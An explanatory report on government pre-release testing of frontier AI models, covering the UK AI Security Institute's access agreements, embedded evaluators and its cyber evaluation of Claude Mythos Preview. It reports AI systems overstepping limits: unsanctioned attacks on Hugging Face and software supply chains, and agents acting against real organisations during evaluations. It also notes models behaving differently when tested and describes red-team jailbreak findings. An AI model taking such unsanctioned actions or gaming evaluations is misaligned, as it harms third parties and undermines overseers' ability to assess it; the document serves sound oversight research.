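# Government Testing of Frontier AI Before Release, and Whether It Should Be Required by Law

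## What government testing before release is

In government testing before release, a public body examines an AI model that its developer has not yet offered to the public. The testing concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In Britain the testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers mostly give both bodies access to unreleased models voluntarily, and people inside and outside government disagree about whether the law should require it.

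Government testing is one form of pre-deployment testing, in which someone outside the developer's own teams tests a model before its release.

### From training to release

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Its staff test these checkpoints and often start using the model for their own work well before customers can. Outside testers usually come in towards the end. The developer then chooses between a full release, which lets anyone use the model, and a staged release, which gives it to a few organisations (trusted partners) first. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the cybersecurity risks. Some developers go further than a full release and publish the weights. Nobody can recall published weights, which is one reason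 to test early.

Some outside testers get access to a model earlier than others. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI also reported that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

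Just before release is a natural time for a public body to step in, but a test at that point comes too late for anything a model does while only the developer is using it. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much too early in development for a test of the final checkpoint to catch it. Apollo was preparing at the time to place its own evaluators inside developers' offices, so it had a stake in the argument, but its point about timing still holds.

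### What testers look for

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control and harm to society. The institute's present programme covers roughly the same areas.

Tests for misuse measure how much a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, beyond what that person could do without it. A model that helps a novice through the steps where novices usually fail adds much more than one that repeats a textbook.

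Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Testers search for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers to find weaknesses. Results on safeguards mean little without results on capability, because jailbreaking a model without dangerous capabilities poses little danger.

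Loss of control means human overseers can no longer constrain what a system does. Testers check whether a system can do things that might lead to this, such as deceive its operators, copy itself to other computers, or adapt to attempts to intervene. These abilities are hard to test for because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

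The fourth area, harm to society, covers biased output, manipulation and effects on democracy. Some tests for these harms can only be run once the public is using the model, because they need usage data and incident reports.

A single release can involve many of these tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, laboratory biology planning, and offensive cybersecurity. Even a broad set of tests has limits. Testing only the bare model may underrate the product, because much of what an AI agent can do depends on its harness, the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities, and it ruled out using them to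 declare any system "safe".

### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models. They are best placed to do so because they have the weights, the training records and the people who built the system, but they also have a product to sell. In 2023, the UK government complained that developers' tests followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results.

Private evaluators exist partly to meet that complaint. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Those companies give it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text that a model produces as it works towards an answer.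 Evaluators without such relationships are in a much weaker position. Emma Hatheway, a student of technology policy at Columbia University, observes that developers often deny such groups full access to models and training data (Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

In the autumn of 2026 two developers announced closer arrangements in which evaluators work inside their offices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic promised "employee-like access" to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the terms. Six METR employees use company equipment and have internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive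 information. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category.

When a company has a right of redaction, it decides how broadly to interpret that right, so much depends on whether readers learn that the company has used it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. Despite the redaction right, METR also published a finding less welcome to Anthropic, that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

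OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. It also sees the report in advance and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

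Apollo has six people and four months for the work. Its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

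OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Researchers who spoke to NPR thought the programme fell far short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. One of those two, Apollo, can talk only to employees OpenAI approves. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited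 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, criticised the gap between promise and programme but was glad the programme existed, given that no one had forced OpenAI to do anything.

Government bodies have classified knowledge and public accountability, which private evaluators lack. A tester may need to know state secrets to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, and the UK government argued for this reason that only governments can run evaluations touching national security. A government tester also answers to ministers, and through them to a legislature, and does not need a developer's money to survive. But governments have to get the models from somebody else before they can test them. Developers hold the weights, and private owners control nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway.

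### Seeing, publishing and stopping

A government may have the power to access an AI model, publish findings about it, or stop its release. It can have any one of these powers without the others, but discussions of government testing often treat them as one.

Testers can have different kinds of access to a model, so saying that a government "has access" tells readers little without specifying which kind. A tester may get the finished product through the same interface customers use, an early checkpoint, a version without safeguards, or the raw chains of thought. Solaiman has noted that reproducing someone else's test may even require the model's weights.

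A body with access to a model before release might not publish its findings. It may have agreed to confidentiality, or judge that a detailed account of a weakness would mostly help attackers. In either case, its findings go to the developer and to officials. A government can also publish findings without privileged access, since any competent laboratory can examine a model and report on it once it is on sale. The AI Security Institute tests leading models both before and after launch.

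A government can have the power to stop a release through licensing, also called preclearance, which bars a developer from releasing a model until a public body approves it. It can also have the power to order a model withdrawn after release, as when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 under a government order in June 2026. An official with such power need not have tested the model, and could act on a warning from a rival company, a private evaluator or an intelligence agency.

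AISI has the first power, by agreement, but not the third. Its founding document stated that it was not a regulator and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The White House considered a similar separation in May 2026, under a plan for intelligence and cybersecurity officials to review new models without necessarily blocking their release. Hatheway objected that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That is too strong if developers act on what testers tell them, or if ministers use an early warning to prepare defences, and the British government founded its institute in the hope of both. But Hatheway's objection is right to the extent that the developer makes the final decision, and a tester with no power to stop a release can only try to persuade it.

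### What access rests on

A developer may open a model to testers on any of four bases, the weakest of which is a promise. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge does not specify which evaluators, which models or how much access. Altman's promise in September and the terms OpenAI offered in November show how much latitude a company has in applying such a promise.

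CAISI works through voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Access remains voluntary because a developer may lawfully refuse to sign an agreement. A signed agreement settles more of the terms of access in writing, but it does not end disputes about scope, as Apollo's complaint in December shows.

A government can also make access a condition of its contracts by refusing to buy AI systems from any developer that will not submit its models for testing. How well this works depends on how much the developer wants the government's business, and a company that doesn't want government customers can ignore the condition.

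A legal duty binds the developer whether or not it wants anything from the government. Drug companies have a comparable duty to run clinical trials under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration sets. A public body's power to impose such a duty is statutory when an act of a legislature grants it. The duty can still be narrow. A legislature might require developers to show their models to a testing body without giving that body authority over release, or it might require them to arrange tests without giving any official access to the model.

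People disagree about whether the law should require government testing of frontier AI before release. Some argue that a legal duty would undermine the cooperation that good testing depends on, because companies that now volunteer information would start to hand over only what the law demands. Others argue that cooperation is unreliable without a legal duty, because a company can end it just when a test matters most.

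## The UK AI Security Institute and access by agreement

Britain got access to unreleased models by asking AI companies for it. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. *Ground zero for AI safety*, by the journalist Billy Perrigo (2025), reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from the economy to the risks of AI. He then persuaded each of them to let British officials test their latest models before release. A taskforce that the government had set up a month earlier, modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit, would do the testing.

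The official record is vaguer. In a joint statement with Sunak, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the chief executives agreed to "work closely with" the taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The statement does not mention access before release. Sunak himself announced on 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), that the three companies had committed to "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. Under that wording, a few days with a finished model would count as early access, and a place at the front of the queue for a product already on sale might count as priority access. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

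### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and launched the institute there as the successor to the taskforce. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI to discuss testing. In the text they agreed, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. Developers accepted a responsibility to test their own systems, and governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders tested them too, before and after deployment. No company promised to hand over a model, and the text sets no deadlines or penalties.

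Politicians described the outcome in stronger terms. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's existing access.

Six days later, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave a more careful account to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, recorded in its *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) had agreed to work with governments on testing before they released their next models. When an MP asked about access, he referred her to the Bletchley text, which contains no commitment on access. He also told her the agreement was non-binding and the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

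Officials were negotiating separate access agreements with the three companies from the Downing Street meeting. Clifford called the agreements hugely complex because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. He told MPs that Britain wanted testers to have a model in whatever form the public would get it, which for a chatbot meant access through a chatbot. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers should be able to do the same. Britain was not asking for the weights. It did want "logging-free access", both so that no developer could use the testers' questions in a future version of the model and because a list of a government's questions about biological weapons would itself be sensitive.

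Clifford also explained why the government wanted to be involved. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no serious competitor at the time. He expected very strong commercial pressure to release the next model early.

### The dispute of 2024

In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given Britain the access that Sunak had announced. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it.

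In their replies, the companies did not deny the claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A spokesperson for Meta argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Others at the companies worried about intellectual property leaks and release delays.

It is harder to tell whether anyone had broken a promise. In the discussion below the newsletter, one commenter suspected that the commitment was only the Bletchley session. Another thought that the companies had probably made some kind of handshake agreement and violated its spirit, but that nobody could accuse them of breaking a specific written commitment. The second view fits the documents best. Observers also disagreed about who had made the promise. Sunak had named three companies in June, the newsletter counted Meta among the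 companies that had broken it, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The AI Security Institute had announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, which is compatible with Politico's account if the models came from Google DeepMind.

The most developed criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published in May under the subheading "Testing without teeth". Citing the press reports, it said that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access the government's institute had requested. It also argued that the access developers did give was too shallow. Testers could usually send prompts to a model but could not examine its training data. A developer could also change the model after the test, so the public might be using something quite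 different from what the government's institute had examined.

The critics' main objection was that the institute had no legal power to block a release or attach conditions to one. They compared it to a drug regulator that tests medicines to the manufacturer's own standards and cannot refuse approval. They wanted Parliament to let the institute compel access to models, training data and documentation, and block models that seemed too unsafe. They warned that regulatory systems of this kind typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

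This criticism is still partly right, because the institute cannot stop a release. But its implicit prediction that voluntary access would keep weakening was wrong.

### How access became routine

By the end of 2024, two of the companies Politico had named were giving the institute access to models before release. The institute published a pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and another of OpenAI's o1 in December, having conducted both with its American counterpart. A year later, it was testing a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model might act against its users' intentions.

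More formal agreements followed. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes memorandums of understanding between the British government and Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. Each includes commitments to work with AISI. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intent that is usually not legally enforceable.

Microsoft announced its own agreement with AISI in May 2026, two and a half years after it took part in the Bletchley session. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. Microsoft and AISI will also study how conversational AI affects people who use it in sensitive situations. Microsoft announced an agreement with the American centre on the same day.

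In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies, and that only the United States had anything comparable. Sandle does not name the exceptions, and one missing developer could matter a great deal if its models were among the most capable. The claim also does not cover Chinese developers. AISI tests some of their models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it does not need permission to test that model because anyone can download the weights.

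Britain passed no law in this period that would explain the change. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, credits early political support, freedom to operate, funding and the ability to attract talented people. He was speaking to Marta Granados Hernández for her August 2026 article for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. She adds that hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped build trust with the companies. Beaumont says developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous and reproducible. Insiders would naturally favour such explanations, but the companies' own accounts also support them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into testing at several stages of a model's development. Clark had also changed his tone. Granados Hernández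 quotes him calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

### What each side supplies

In 2023 Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for the institute, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at that level until the end of the decade. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the government's backing at £360 million and the staff at about 100. The staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Pay below the most senior posts goes up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but many of the staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some describe working for the government as a "tour of duty".

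Developers supply the models, and they now supply much more than Clifford was asking for in 2023. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and the American centre. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Tom Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists models before deployment, internal documentation, tools that customers never see, and details of how the safeguards work among the things the companies provided. According to The New York Times, however, AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

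When AISI tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, for example, OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards would stop someone seeking help with a biological weapon. It gave AISI "helpful-only" variants of the models, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. These let testers see what a model can do without first defeating its safeguards. OpenAI also let AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitor, a separate model that checks conversations for dangerous content. If an attack gets past the monitor, the monitor's chain of thought may help testers understand why.

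AISI tested in rounds, reporting problems as OpenAI worked on its defences. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing the products, the way it enforced its usage policies, and the training of its classifiers, the automated filters that pick out harmful requests and answers. Granados Hernández, then a Google policy fellow at CEPA, writes that OpenAI fixed all of the vulnerabilities before it released GPT-5. Whittaker's summary of OpenAI's account reports fixes but doesn't say that they were complete.

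AISI and its American counterpart attacked successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filtering system that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses including universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic responded with a larger redesign, adjusting particular filters and changing the system's architecture.

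Both accounts come from companies with an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, but each company admitted that government testers had found serious weaknesses in its defences, which is some reason to believe them. The fixes did not make the products permanently secure. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

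In return, developers benefit from the government's national security expertise. Microsoft gives this as a reason for its agreement, and adds that testing helps build public trust in AI systems. A favourable result from a British government body carries more weight than one from the company itself, particularly with governments that don't want to rely on the companies or on classified American assessments.

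### What AISI has published

AISI summarised two years of this work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By then it had tested more than 30 systems. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed a software task that would take a human expert an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. On cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice, the average success rate rose from about 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used a frontier model than for those who had only the internet. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before.

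AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. These attacks got answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But AISI also found that some safeguards had become much harder to beat. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in one leading system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

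The widely cited 40-fold figure is easy to overinterpret, because it compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. AISI saw much less progress in other areas, and basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

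AISI does not say which developers make that effort. It leaves the two systems in the 40-fold comparison unnamed and states that it does not mean to compare particular models or developers. A hospital or bank choosing between products therefore learns that safeguards differ widely, but not which developers have the better ones. A developer with poor safeguards also avoids embarrassment that might have pushed it to improve them.

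AISI does name models in other publications, the best-known being its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. It has generally been more willing to publish what a named model can do than how well a named developer's safeguards work. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a working jailbreak, but not the developer's name.

Mian told MPs in 2023 that the institute wanted to work as openly as possible. By his account, the government decides how to strike the fine balance between protecting sensitive information and publishing enough to give people confidence in the tests. Its agreements with developers may limit that choice, because Clifford said they put commercial secrets at stake. According to The New York Times, AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies.

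### Whether dependence softens the verdict

AISI could not do its present work without the developers' cooperation. It could still test models after release, but it would lose access to early versions, helpful-only variants and the engineers who explain how a safeguard works. It also hires from the companies it tests, and staff who join temporarily may well expect to go back. AISI and its staff therefore have reasons to be tactful, which could affect what it publishes even if nobody behaves corruptly.

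Financial ties to developers add to the worry. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, and gave up a large gain as the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. More recently, developers have begun to fund one of the institute's programmes, the Alignment Project. According to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), OpenAI gave about £5.6 million and Microsoft gave further support, which brought the total to more than £27 million. The project funds research on how to keep AI systems under human control, not tests of OpenAI's models. Even so, a body that judges a company's products is in a more comfortable position if it takes no money from that company.

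In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute raised the possibility that AISI could absorb companies' priorities from its partners and recruits, so that its tests would be honest but still miss what mattered most to everyone else. Many evaluators had told the Institute's researchers that current testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators, because companies gave priority to performance and to problems that could damage their reputations.

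AISI's record of unwelcome findings, on the other hand, suggests that it is independent. The usual example, its jailbreaks of every system it tested, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the finding singled out no developer and because developers benefit from learning about a vulnerability before their customers do. The UK government also presented the result gently. When it announced the report, it acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable and immediately added that "huge strides are being made".

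Findings about named models are better evidence. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks compromise a piece of software to reach the people who rely on it. This was a specific criticism of one company's leading product. AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. An institute that mainly wanted to please would have had good reason to keep quiet about both the model and its own mistake.

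So the evidence doesn't support the idea that AISI routinely suppresses bad news. Its reliance on developers for access may still have a milder effect on what it tests, or on whether it names the developer with the weakest safeguards. That is harder to rule out, because outsiders cannot compare the published findings with the private ones. The hardest case would be if AISI found a serious problem days before a launch and the developer disagreed about the danger. AISI could warn ministers and the company, and it could publish its findings at the risk of losing access to the next model, but the developer could still release this one.

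The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it now credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but maintained its legal objection that AISI depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and that no regulator was ready to act on AISI's findings.

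## The testing of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of how a government test works, because AISI named the model, described the set-up and published the scores. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings six days later. Anthropic had already decided to keep the model from the public, so the report could not change that, but it gave everyone else a second opinion on Anthropic's claim about the model, which few of them could check themselves.

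### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company then found the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maintainers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could use this ability as easily as defenders.

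In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. They gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had since fixed, and asked for exploits, which are working methods of attack. Opus 4.6 produced an exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The researchers attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that other developers' models would acquire it too.

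Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because a defender searching for flaws can look much like an attacker.

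No law or government order required any of this, and, as the system card notes, neither did Anthropic's own safety policy. The company chose who received the model and on what terms.

### What AISI tested

Anthropic says it gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber, biological and other risks. It does not name AISI, but its summary of the outside cyber tests closely matches AISI's published results. According to that summary, the testers used an early snapshot of the model.

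AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for two kinds of task. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". AISI grades these challenges at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Some expert tasks call for ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

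AISI averaged Mythos Preview's results over five runs. It limited each run to 2.5 million tokens for the two easier levels and 50 million for the two harder ones. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each challenge tests only one skill, whereas a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

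Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts with the same token limit.

The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of them. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Much of the new model's advantage came from the three attempts in which it completed the attack.

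The comparison with Opus 4.6 is fair because both models had the same number of attempts and the same budget. Comparisons with older models are less exact because AISI gave some of them only five attempts at the full budget and stopped the oldest two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, at 10 million tokens.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computing, so AISI concluded that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

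Estimates of human working time are also rough. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes a human 20 hours, while Anthropic's summary says that what appears to be the same simulation would take an expert "over 10 hours". Both can be true, but they give readers quite different impressions.

The most important limitation was that the range had no security staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, whereas a real intruder might lose access as soon as someone noticed. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had got inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

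Some press coverage did not make that distinction. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* stated that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested it on a hardened network.

### Why the budget matters

A model that completes an attack in three of ten attempts appears to fail most of the time. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The chance of at least one success is

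1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

or about 83 per cent. Somebody who can afford five attempts should therefore expect to succeed.

The 83 per cent figure is imprecise because ten attempts are too few to estimate the underlying success rate well. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Five attempts would give a 29 per cent chance of at least one success at the bottom of that range and more than 99 per cent at the top. The figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when all five are against the same company, since the first failure may alert its staff. The assumption is more reasonable for an attacker who tries five different companies and doesn't mind which one he gets into.

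A tester can also allow more tokens for each attempt, which is not equivalent to making more attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, a single attempt by Mythos Preview has roughly a 30 per cent chance of success. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each use the same total but, based on AISI's results, would all fail. A tester who made only the short attempts would wrongly report that the model could not complete the task.

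McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found a similar pattern outside cybersecurity. They compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of inference compute and found that splitting it into several shorter attempts helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where each action changes what the model has to deal with next.

AISI had begun collecting evidence on token budgets before the Mythos test. In March 2026 it published results from a joint study with Irregular, a private testing laboratory. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks in that study were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gave the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. An assessor might judge that model safe from the first score and dangerous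 from the second.

In July, AISI warned more broadly that testing models with small token budgets understates both their abilities and how fast they are improving. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. On its single cyber challenges, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

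More computing does not help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. The gains seem to be largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Hacking is therefore among the skills that tests with small computing budgets are most likely to underestimate.

Larger token budgets need not make testing prohibitively expensive. In the March study, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the total cost grows because testers need many tasks and several runs of each. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), published on 3 July, quotes AISI as acknowledging that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A legal duty to test means little without a minimum budget, because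 a developer could run an honest but cheap test and get a reassuring score.

Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so three successes in ten is better read as a minimum.

### What the results can support

A test can show that a model has a capability even if nobody understands how the model works internally. For example, a model that takes over a simulated network three times can take over networks of that kind. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because the model might have succeeded with more tokens, better software around it or another try. A model that succeeds in one of ten attempts on average will fail ten in a row about 35 per cent of the time.

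In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI had received after its first report. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate on The Last Ones had really doubled, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. The April result on Cooling Tower therefore did not hold for a later checkpoint with the same model name.

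Testers are often short of time as well. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after it first used the model widely inside the company. According to the system card, lack of time severely limited an outside test of the model's ability to do AI research, because the experiments take long to run. Andon Labs, a private evaluator, tested how the model behaved as a business competitor but had access only to an earlier version. Anthropic said it regretted being unable to provide the final one.

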